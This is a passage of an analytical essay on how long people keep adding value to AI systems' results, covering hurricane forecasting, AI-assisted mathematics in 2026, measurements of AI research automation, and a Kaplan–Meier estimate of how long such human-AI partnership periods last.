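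The error trend gives a rough estimate of the latest date by which models are likely to have overtaken unaided forecasters. In the eastern Pacific, official track errors one to three days ahead have fallen by 60–70% since 1990, or about 3% a year. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based model had a two-day track error there 31% larger than the official one. At 3% a year, official forecasts take about nine years to improve by that much. If the gap has always been about this size, a single model could match the official forecasts of 1990 by about 2000. The forecasters of 1990 already had computer help, so models must have overtaken unaided forecasters earlier than that.

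### How much of the gain came from averaging

In the 2023 to 2025 seasons, forecasters' official track forecasts in the Atlantic were about as skilful as the main consensus programs, which combine models without human forecasters. Both did better than the best single model over the whole period, the European one, which had about 5% less skill.

Averaging works because models make different mistakes. Suppose there are n models with no bias, each with a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is:

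σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If σ is the typical error of a single model, averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 gives an error of 0.82σ, a reduction of 18% without any new information about the storm. Adding more models of the same kind can never bring the error below 0.77σ. Adding a model that makes different mistakes can reduce it much more.

The table gives average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles. All forecasts in a column cover the same cases. The last model listed is from Google DeepMind and was in its first season.

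| Forecast | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | E. Pacific, 2 days | E. Pacific, 3 days | E. Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European physics-based model | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| Simple consensus | 60.1 | 98.8 | 189.7 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 128.3 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Official forecast | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
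| DeepMind | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Number of cases | 135 | 103 | 59 | 116 | 87 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, the official forecast's error two days ahead was 16 miles smaller than the European model's. The simple consensus had an error 5.1 miles smaller than that model's, and HCCA's was 12.7 miles smaller, so a program could provide about four-fifths of the forecasters' improvement. In the eastern Pacific, it could provide 84%.

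Even the remaining fifth may not reflect human judgment. Forecasters could consult DeepMind's model in 2025, but the Center added it to some of its consensus programs only in 2026, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The official forecasts may have beaten HCCA in 2025 because the forecasters had a better model to consult.

### DeepMind's model

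*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) describes the model, WeatherNext Cyclones. The model takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one, without solving physical equations. It then uses its own prediction as input for the following step, up to 15 days ahead. Random variation inside the network makes each run different. The Center scores the average track and intensity from 50 or more runs.

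Earlier AI weather models predicted hurricanes' tracks well but greatly underestimated their strength. They were trained on atmospheric data with a grid of about 28 km, which is too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on about 20 terabytes of such data and about 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 past storms, including their actual wind speeds. Training on both together also improved the track forecasts, by the equivalent of about six hours of lead time at long range.

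On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the average of the European Centre's physics-based runs. The European forecasts reached a 230 km error at about 3.75 days ahead. Three days ahead, the model's intensity error was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a high-resolution American model built for hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain that would normally take about a decade.

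These comparisons were with other models, not with forecasters. Alet and colleagues also tested adding the model to the Center's consensus programs. This improved the track consensus by 18–38%, depending on the forecast's range, and the intensity consensus by 5–14%. DeepMind's model alone was also much better than the old consensus at predicting track. The old consensus was still better at predicting intensity at long range, so the physics-based models were contributing something that DeepMind's model lacked.

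### Official track forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's track error was 16% smaller than the official one two days ahead and 18% smaller three days ahead. This lead, which Cangialosi and colleagues call slight, was more than twice the official forecasts' lead over HCCA. DeepMind's error was only 2% smaller at four days and was 3% larger at five. In the eastern Pacific, its error was about the same as the official one up to a day and a half ahead, but 14% smaller at three days and 22% smaller at five.

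These averages come from a small number of storms, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to share errors. The five-day figures are the least certain. Some AI models' forecasts did not always arrive in time for forecasters to use them in 2025, though DeepMind's were available often enough to qualify for the Center's comparison.

The model probably helped the forecasters. Official skill three days ahead in the eastern Pacific rose to 75.6%, from an average of 68.5% over the previous five years. But in both basins the official three-day error was closer to HCCA's than to DeepMind's, which suggests that forecasters gave the new model less weight than its accuracy justified. Alet and colleagues found that the best weight for it in a consensus was often much larger than an equal share. The forecasters' caution was reasonable, because the model had no record in live use.

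By 2026 the forecasters knew how good DeepMind's model was but still did not catch up. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami television station WPLG Local 10, reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that DeepMind's lead over the official track forecasts reached 30% at five days. James Franklin, the Center's former branch chief, compiled the figures, which covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reported that DeepMind was still ahead in both oceans in mid-October.

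Results for the whole 2026 season are not out yet. The Center published its 2025 report at the end of March 2026, so its 2026 report will probably appear in spring 2027. That report will contain little data on Atlantic hurricanes, because only one of the ten named storms there became a hurricane, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*).

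Forecasters moved only part of the way towards the DeepMind model's track for Hurricane Isaias. Conventional models initially sent the storm towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's sent it towards the Florida Panhandle. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reported that the Center moved its track east on 7 October, but that the new track still lay west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's. Isaias came ashore on 9 October near Destin, in the Panhandle.

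Forecasters with the model predict a hurricane's track better than they did without it, but worse than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern, on average, when they pooled other researchers' experiments on human-AI teams.

### Intensity

Forecasters have done better on intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecasts and DeepMind's both had an error of 14.6 knots three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the official error was 10.5 knots and DeepMind's was 12.9. The two were about equally accurate again in the first part of the 2026 season. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the Center's blended forecast had predicted the intensity of Isaias better than DeepMind's had.

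But forecasters also have to beat the consensus programs, which are the stronger competition on intensity. From 2023 to 2025, the official intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the best of these programs in both basins, and by September 2026 HCCA had the best intensity results of the season. People may therefore already add almost nothing to the average intensity forecast.

The human contribution could be larger for rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. One measure of success is the number of correct predictions divided by the sum of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. On storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts scored higher than the models available at the time. Alet and colleagues report that DeepMind's model scored 0.5, while leading operational models scored just under 0.3. Neither comparison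 includes both DeepMind's model and the forecasters, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

The programs can still improve. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that two DeepMind models continued to predict winds that were too weak, even after further training on the data used in live forecasting. But such errors may be easy to reduce. The European Centre's AI model had shown no skill in forecasting intensity in 2025. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) made its intensity forecasts competitive with the best operational ones, including for rapid intensification, by adding a simple correction that takes little computation.

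### Consistency and warnings

Forecasters deliberately keep the official track steady between updates, which average error doesn't measure. A model's track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and officials can't keep reversing an evacuation, so forecasters move the official track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. Lowry writes that the Center knows this makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate. From 2023 to 2025 its Atlantic track forecasts were about as accurate as the simple consensus four and five days ahead, but they changed less between updates.

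When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on a shift to the east. Franklin thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner. That helps people who have to act on the forecast, but it may not require a human forecaster. A program could average its last few runs to make its forecasts steadier, and nobody seems to have tested whether DeepMind's model would keep its lead if it did this.

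Forecasters can also add a lot when the models disagree. Before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the models disagreed widely because steering winds were weak. Four days before landfall, the official forecast had a track error of only 11 nautical miles, and it beat nearly all the available models over the life of the storm, according to slides from the Center's parent agency, NOAA. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the Center make this forecast. Both accounts can be true, since the forecasters had to decide which model to rely on.

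Dan Brown, who heads operations at the Center, told eNCA that specialists are becoming "more important than ever", because an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. That work may well improve intensity forecasts and warnings. But it probably no longer improves the track forecast much, since the official track trails the model by up to 30%.

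### Why people kept up for so long

Forecasters predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than any individual model until 2025, at least 25 years after models had probably overtaken people working without them. Forecasters' lead ended earlier if the comparison is with a consensus program, which combines several models, because the official forecasts were only as accurate as the consensus over 2023–25. Their lead in predicting intensity either ended very recently or hasn't ended yet.

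Forecasters remain useful for a long time partly because their forecasts can be blended with a model's. A chess player has to accept the engine's move or replace it, but a forecaster can shift a track by 20 miles. Blending in a weaker forecast reduces the error as long as the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is below the ratio of the better forecast's typical error to the weaker one's. If a forecaster's own errors are 25% larger than the model's, their judgment still helps at any correlation below 0.8, provided it gets the right weight. A forecaster can therefore be less accurate than the model and still improve its results for years. The benefit shrinks when the forecaster relies on the same models, because their errors become more correlated.

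The physics-based models also improved slowly. Global models predicted tracks best but were too coarse to predict intensity. Models with a fine enough grid for intensity did worse on track and could cover only a limited region, because running a fine grid over the whole globe took too much computing power. No single model was best at both, so forecasters had to combine them until good consensus programs existed.

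Data on storms were also scarce. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, but nobody can produce extra hurricanes. The Center issued only 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, and rapid intensification accounted for about a tenth of them. DeepMind partly got around this by training on decades of weather from the whole planet, most of it without hurricanes. The model then needed the few thousand storm records only to learn what it could not learn from ordinary weather.

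## What people still contribute to mathematics and AI research in 2026

The National Hurricane Center can score a forecaster and a model on the same storm. Mathematicians have no equivalent test, because they only need to prove a theorem once. If a mathematician and an AI prove it together, nobody finds out whether the AI could have proved it alone. One can still ask who chose the problem, supplied a method, steered the search, checked the proof and explained it.

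### From olympiad medals to open problems

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Their score was at silver-medal level, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, which was enough for a gold-medal score. They worked from the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contest's time limit.

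Olympiad problems have known solutions. In 2026 AI also began to settle questions that mathematicians had left open:

| Date in 2026 | Result | AI used |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI model |
| By July | Proof for Erdős problem 1196 | A language model, used by a 23-year-old amateur, Liam Price |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Anthropic's Fable |
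| August | Large advance on a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude |
| October | Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | An OpenAI model |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | An unreleased version of Claude |

A polynomial function's Jacobian determinant measures how much the function stretches or squashes space around a point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and is not zero, another polynomial function can undo the first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends several inputs to the same output, so no function can undo it. The counterexample fitted into one social media post, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian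 conjecture is false thanx’* points out that its brevity made it easy for other mathematicians to check. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October, with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The AI thus seems to have supplied the central method for a question that people had posed. Her remark does not show how much OpenAI's staff steered the model.

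### Two results on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its important zeros (inputs at which the function equals zero) lie on a single line. If true, this proposal, known as the Riemann hypothesis, would tightly limit how much the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Claude contributed to two results on the hypothesis within about three months, and people's roles in the two were quite different.

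In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jared Sumner, the employee running the session, is not a mathematician. He asked Claude to make a genuine attempt at the whole Riemann hypothesis and then mostly sent encouragement, according to a summary of Anthropic's account by MindStudio, an AI software company.

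The full proof came from Alpöge on 20 November. He had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account of the discovery. The table shows who did what in each case.

| Part of the work | August: more zeros on the line | November: the full hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Sumner, who asked for the full hypothesis | Alpöge |
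| Supplying the method | Claude, building on decades of published research | Both; Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument |
| Steering | Almost nobody | Alpöge, who led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together |
| Checking | Two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts; Claude also wrote a proof that a computer can check | A computer, with two organisations endorsing the result |
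| Explaining | The Anthropic mathematicians, in a short note for experts | Nobody yet |

Claude produced a partial result without mathematical guidance and, three months later, a full proof with guidance from Alpöge. This suggests that the guidance mattered, but a stronger model could account for the whole difference. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the same model the same problem without Alpöge.

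Checking a proof now takes much less human work. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions and from earlier results. People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). They can do this by reading the statement and the definitions it relies on, without following the rest of the code. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the day after it was announced.

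Claude can also write such formal proofs for theorems that people have already proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude spent about eleven days in August producing a complete Lean proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s.

Nobody can yet explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predate AI.

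Ten weeks before this proof appeared, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. By that standard, work on the Riemann hypothesis has barely started, and people have plenty left to do. But the statement is about the purpose of mathematics, and it does not show that people will remain better than AI at explaining proofs.

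### Elliptic-curve searches as joint work

People's contribution is easier to see in recent searches for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. Drawing a line through two solutions usually gives a third. The rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others this way.

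Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so a person supplied the method and AI helped others get more out of it. Nobody has settled the deeper question behind the searches, which is whether ranks have an upper limit.

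This search produces a score that can keep rising, unlike the proof of a single famous theorem. One could run the same AI with the same computing power, with and without a mathematician choosing where to look, and compare the ranks reached. The records alone cannot show how much of the gain came from AI, from people, or from more computing.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured their agents

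AI companies repeatedly give their agents similar research tasks, so they can count how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

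Two months earlier, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had explained how OpenAI judges success. An AI agent judged whether each session had succeeded. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. If the November figures come from the same method, they may omit many of the tasks where human judgment matters most, because those are often the hardest to score.

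The figures also cover only work that researchers chose to give to agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if researchers have been giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

The September report comes closer to measuring what people did. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some interventions probably rescued a failing run. In other cases, the researcher may have changed their mind about the goal or interrupted an agent that would have succeeded anyway.

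OpenAI could test whether interventions help by preventing them in a random sample of sessions and comparing the results. Simply comparing sessions with and without interventions would not settle the question, because people are more likely to step in when an agent is in trouble. Sessions with interventions could therefore have a lower success rate even if every intervention helped.

People at OpenAI also set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a model. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. In November, OpenAI still described people as "central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). However, a company might leave research and deployment decisions to people for safety or accountability even if AI would choose better.

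The median researcher's daily AI use rose from a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report. By August the agents were already doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. These numbers don't settle the budget test, because they don't show how much an extra dollar spent on AI or on people would add.

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). This figure counts a one-line fix the same as a new training method, and it does not measure how much worse the changes would have been if the AI had finished them alone.

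### Time horizons

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, compares them with people on set tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long people with relevant expertise take, not by how long the model takes. Its original method fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One can write the curve as:

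chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% for any b. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 6.75 hours. A company that needs reliable work can therefore give the model only tasks much shorter than its horizon.

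Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI models' time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

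Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

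A time horizon compares AI alone with people alone, so it can help show when the complementarity period starts but not when it ends. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, so the period may have begun for such tasks. It probably has not begun for some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

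Everyday research contains more of this messy work than METR's tests do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The lengths he derived from benchmarks were 33 times those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times those on Google's. The internal tasks are closer to the work people do, but the companies chose and scored them differently, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

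### Acceleration at Anthropic

With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR also examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured the pace with a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

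METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and they moved their forecasts of fully automated AI research earlier. Their figure is consistent with a doubling in speed that is 80% due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress that October.

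Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings. Surveying the company's staff would not be a good substitute. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people judge such effects poorly.

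We could learn little about the complementarity period from even a precise estimate of how much slower researchers would be without AI. Researchers and AI produce this progress together, so we would also need to know how much the AI would slow down without the researchers.

### Comparing a researcher and AI with AI alone

None of the figures so far compares a researcher using AI with the same AI working alone on the same task. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) came closer by giving every participant the same task, which was to make a model-training script run faster. It randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone in this comparison used AI, the main result measures the benefit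 of the better model rather than the person's contribution.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents working alone on more open-ended tasks. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers listed the papers' main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' results for the two papers and rejected both.

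The agents proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them quickly after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When each run ended, the agents had spent less than half of the budget for AI use.

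A person could plausibly have helped by telling the agents to persist with a promising idea or to collect better data. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. A commenter suggested that the software directing the agents, rather than the underlying model, might have caused some of the failures. The experiment tested agents alone, so it does not show how much better they would have done with a supervisor.

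AI might need little supervision on some large software projects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, a researcher describes spending one to two hours writing instructions for such projects. The AI then completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on them. It made some poor choices about priorities, but these were not disastrous because it could keep testing and correcting its work.

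The AI did less well at improving an AI research result that people had already optimised. It made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which ones deserved more time. Its mistakes were often obvious to someone who barely knew the project, so the researcher expected large benefits from a person giving it 15 minutes of advice a day, about 3% of an eight-hour workday. But this is one person's estimate, and the researcher also warned that the AI was not very good at using advice.

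*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. One of them compares teams of people and AI, people alone, and AI alone on the same tasks, under rules fixed in advance for how people and AI may interact. The other studies lack this comparison. The rules affect what a win for the mixed team would mean. If the person mainly reviews the AI's work, a win shows that review improves it. If the two mostly work on separate parts, the team may have won only because it had an extra worker.

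Several of the other metrics could help to fill in the picture:

| Metric | What it could say about people's contribution | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human oversight | Whether reviewed work contains fewer errors | People may review the riskiest work most closely |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people still do | Time spent on a task does not show that it helped |
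| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether companies are replacing labour with computing | Prices and the supply of chips also affect it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Where companies still require a person | A rule may reflect caution, not a human advantage |

Chan and colleagues rate the three-way comparison as only moderately feasible, because skilled researchers are expensive and each group must attempt matching tasks. They call for more such experiments, but it is unclear whether anyone has published one on open-ended AI research. Companies may also be reluctant to share results, since evidence that people still add a lot would undermine the marketing of AI agents, and evidence that AI does better alone could alarm the public about jobs and losing control of AI.

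## How long each period lasted and what set its length

People kept improving the machine's results for less than a year in Go and for about 25 years in hurricane track forecasting. The lengths in the other fields depend heavily on which dates one accepts, so the table gives a loose count, a strict count and a working figure for each period. The loose count runs from the earliest plausible date that a machine overtook unaided people to the latest plausible date that a person still helped. The strict count runs from when the machine was clearly ahead to the first sign that people no longer helped. The working figure uses the most likely dates.

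| Case | Loose count | Strict count | Working figure | Finished? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chess | 1997–2017, 20 years | 2006–2007, 1 year | 10 years | Probably | Fair: about 100 games between teams and engines, on unequal hardware |
| Correspondence chess | 1997–2023, 26 years | 2006–2017, 11 years | 14 years | Probably | Weak: mostly players' own accounts |
| Go | 2016–early 2017, under 1 year | None | Under 1 year | Yes | Weak: no match between a team and its own engine |
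| Single protein chains | 2006–2024, 18 years | 2006–2018, 12 years | 14 years | Yes | Good for the end, weak for the start |
| Hurricane tracks | 2000–2025, 25 years | 2000–2023, up to 23 years | 25 years | Yes | Good for the end, weak for the start |
| Hurricane intensity | 2000–2026, at least 26 years | Up to 23 years | At least 26 years | Unclear | Good for recent years, weak for the start |
| Protein complexes | 2006–2024, at least 18 years | Unknown | At least 18 years | Unclear | Mixed results in 2024 |
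| Coding tasks in AI research | Since about 2026 | Not yet begun | Under 1 year so far | No | No test of a team against AI alone |

The hurricane figures are the hardest to compare with the rest. Counted strictly, the track period ended by 2023, because by then the official forecasts were no better than the consensus programs, and it may have ended much earlier. But it probably also began before 2000, so the working figure stays at 25 years. Nobody has dated the start for hurricane intensity or protein complexes, so the table uses the start dates for hurricane tracks and single protein chains.

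The median length of the five finished periods is 20 years on the loose count. On the strict count it is 11 years, if the hurricane period lasted at least 11 years.

### Published estimates

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes the comment in which Gwern Branwen gave Go a year at most and said that the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade". *Nothing to Check*, an essay in a venture capital newsletter, gives chess twenty years and Go "nearly zero". Marmorstein (2026), in *Software's Centaur Era*, counts the chess era in decades.

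All three chess figures can describe the same history. About a decade passed from Rybka in 2006 to the end of the teams' lead, sometime between 2014 and 2017. Twenty years passed from Deep Blue to the 2017 tournament. Including correspondence chess gives 26 years, long enough to call "decades".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave dates for the period in chess instead of a length. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports that he said in February 2026 that, 15 to 20 years earlier, a person checking an AI's moves could beat an AI playing alone. That would be 2006–2011, when teams of people and AIs probably did still have a lead.

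The estimates differ more for protein structure prediction. *Nothing to Check* says the period barely happened, while the table gives it 14 years. The essay's view makes sense if the period starts in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, the first program to predict most structures accurately. The table starts it in 2006 because programs were probably already better than unaided people by then, even though many of their predictions were poor. The period starts later if it is counted from when AI is good at a task than if it is counted from when AI is merely better than people.

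There is little disagreement about Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates top human-level play by a machine to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, more than a year after it beat Lee Sedol. Counted from that date, the period in which people remained useful had zero length, because the version that beat Ke Jie had already beaten leading professionals 60–0.

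The economist Tyler Cowen did much to promote the more hopeful view of centaurs. His 2013 book *Average Is Over* treated human-machine teams as a model for future work. Regan notes on his University at Buffalo page that Cowen saw an earlier version of the freestyle rankings while writing the book. The tournaments used for those rankings had ended in 2008. Gwern called it irresponsible to present centaurs as a stable arrangement when engines were obviously going to keep improving, and remarked a few years later that Cowen no longer mentioned them.

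avturchin's headline turned Gwern's estimates into a general rule that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years. The quoted comment sets no such limit. Three of the five finished periods in the table probably lasted longer than that.

### Selection and unfinished cases

A list of periods that have ended understates how long periods last, because the shorter ones end first. Suppose ten fields entered a complementarity period in 2006, and people stay useful for 10 years in five of them and for 40 years in the other five. In 2026, only the five shorter periods would be over. Those five average 10 years, while all ten average 25.

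The list is also biased in the other direction, because it is likely to miss fields where people stop contributing as soon as a machine overtakes them. Nobody organises centaur tournaments or coins a name for the partnership in those fields. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, may be an example. In spring 2013 five professionals played five programs and won one game, drew one and lost three, according to The Japan Times' *Pro shogi players defeated by computer programs* (2013). Hiroyuki Miura, one of the top-ranked players, was among those who lost. The period in shogi could therefore have begun around 2013, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested a professional with a program against the program alone.

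Statisticians handle unfinished cases with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It takes the finished lengths in order, from shortest to longest. At each one it asks how many periods had lasted at least that long (n) and how many of those ended at that point (d). The estimated share of periods that last longer than t years is the product, over all the endings up to t, of:

1 − d/n

A case that has not ended counts in n for as long as it is known to have lasted, then drops out without being counted as an ending. The estimate below uses the working figures and treats Go's period as one year long.

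| Length | Share lasting longer, finished cases only | Share lasting longer, with the three unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 86% |
| 10 years | 60% | 71% |
| 14 years | 20% | 43% |
| 25 years | 0% | 21% |

For example, five of the eight periods were still running just before 14 years, and two of them (correspondence chess and single protein chains) ended at 14 years. The share therefore falls from 71% to 71% × (1 − 2/5), or 43%.

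The median is 14 years in both columns, but including the unfinished cases doubles the share of periods that last longer than that. The share also never reaches zero in the last column, because the period for hurricane intensity was unfinished and had already lasted longer than every finished one. A field that has only just entered its period gives us almost no information about how long periods last. The coding tasks, for example, don't affect any of these numbers, because their period had lasted less than a year, which is shorter than any finished one.

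Eight cases are far too few for a precise answer. The usual formula (Greenwood's) gives a standard error of about 19 percentage points for the 43%, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 80%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes independent cases and exact lengths. The two kinds of chess used the same engines, and the two hurricane cases come from the same forecasters. DeepMind's programs ended three of the five finished periods, in Go, protein structure prediction and hurricane tracks. Those three endings may reflect one company's methods and choice of problems more than how long people usually stay useful.

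### Whether a slow crossing means a long period

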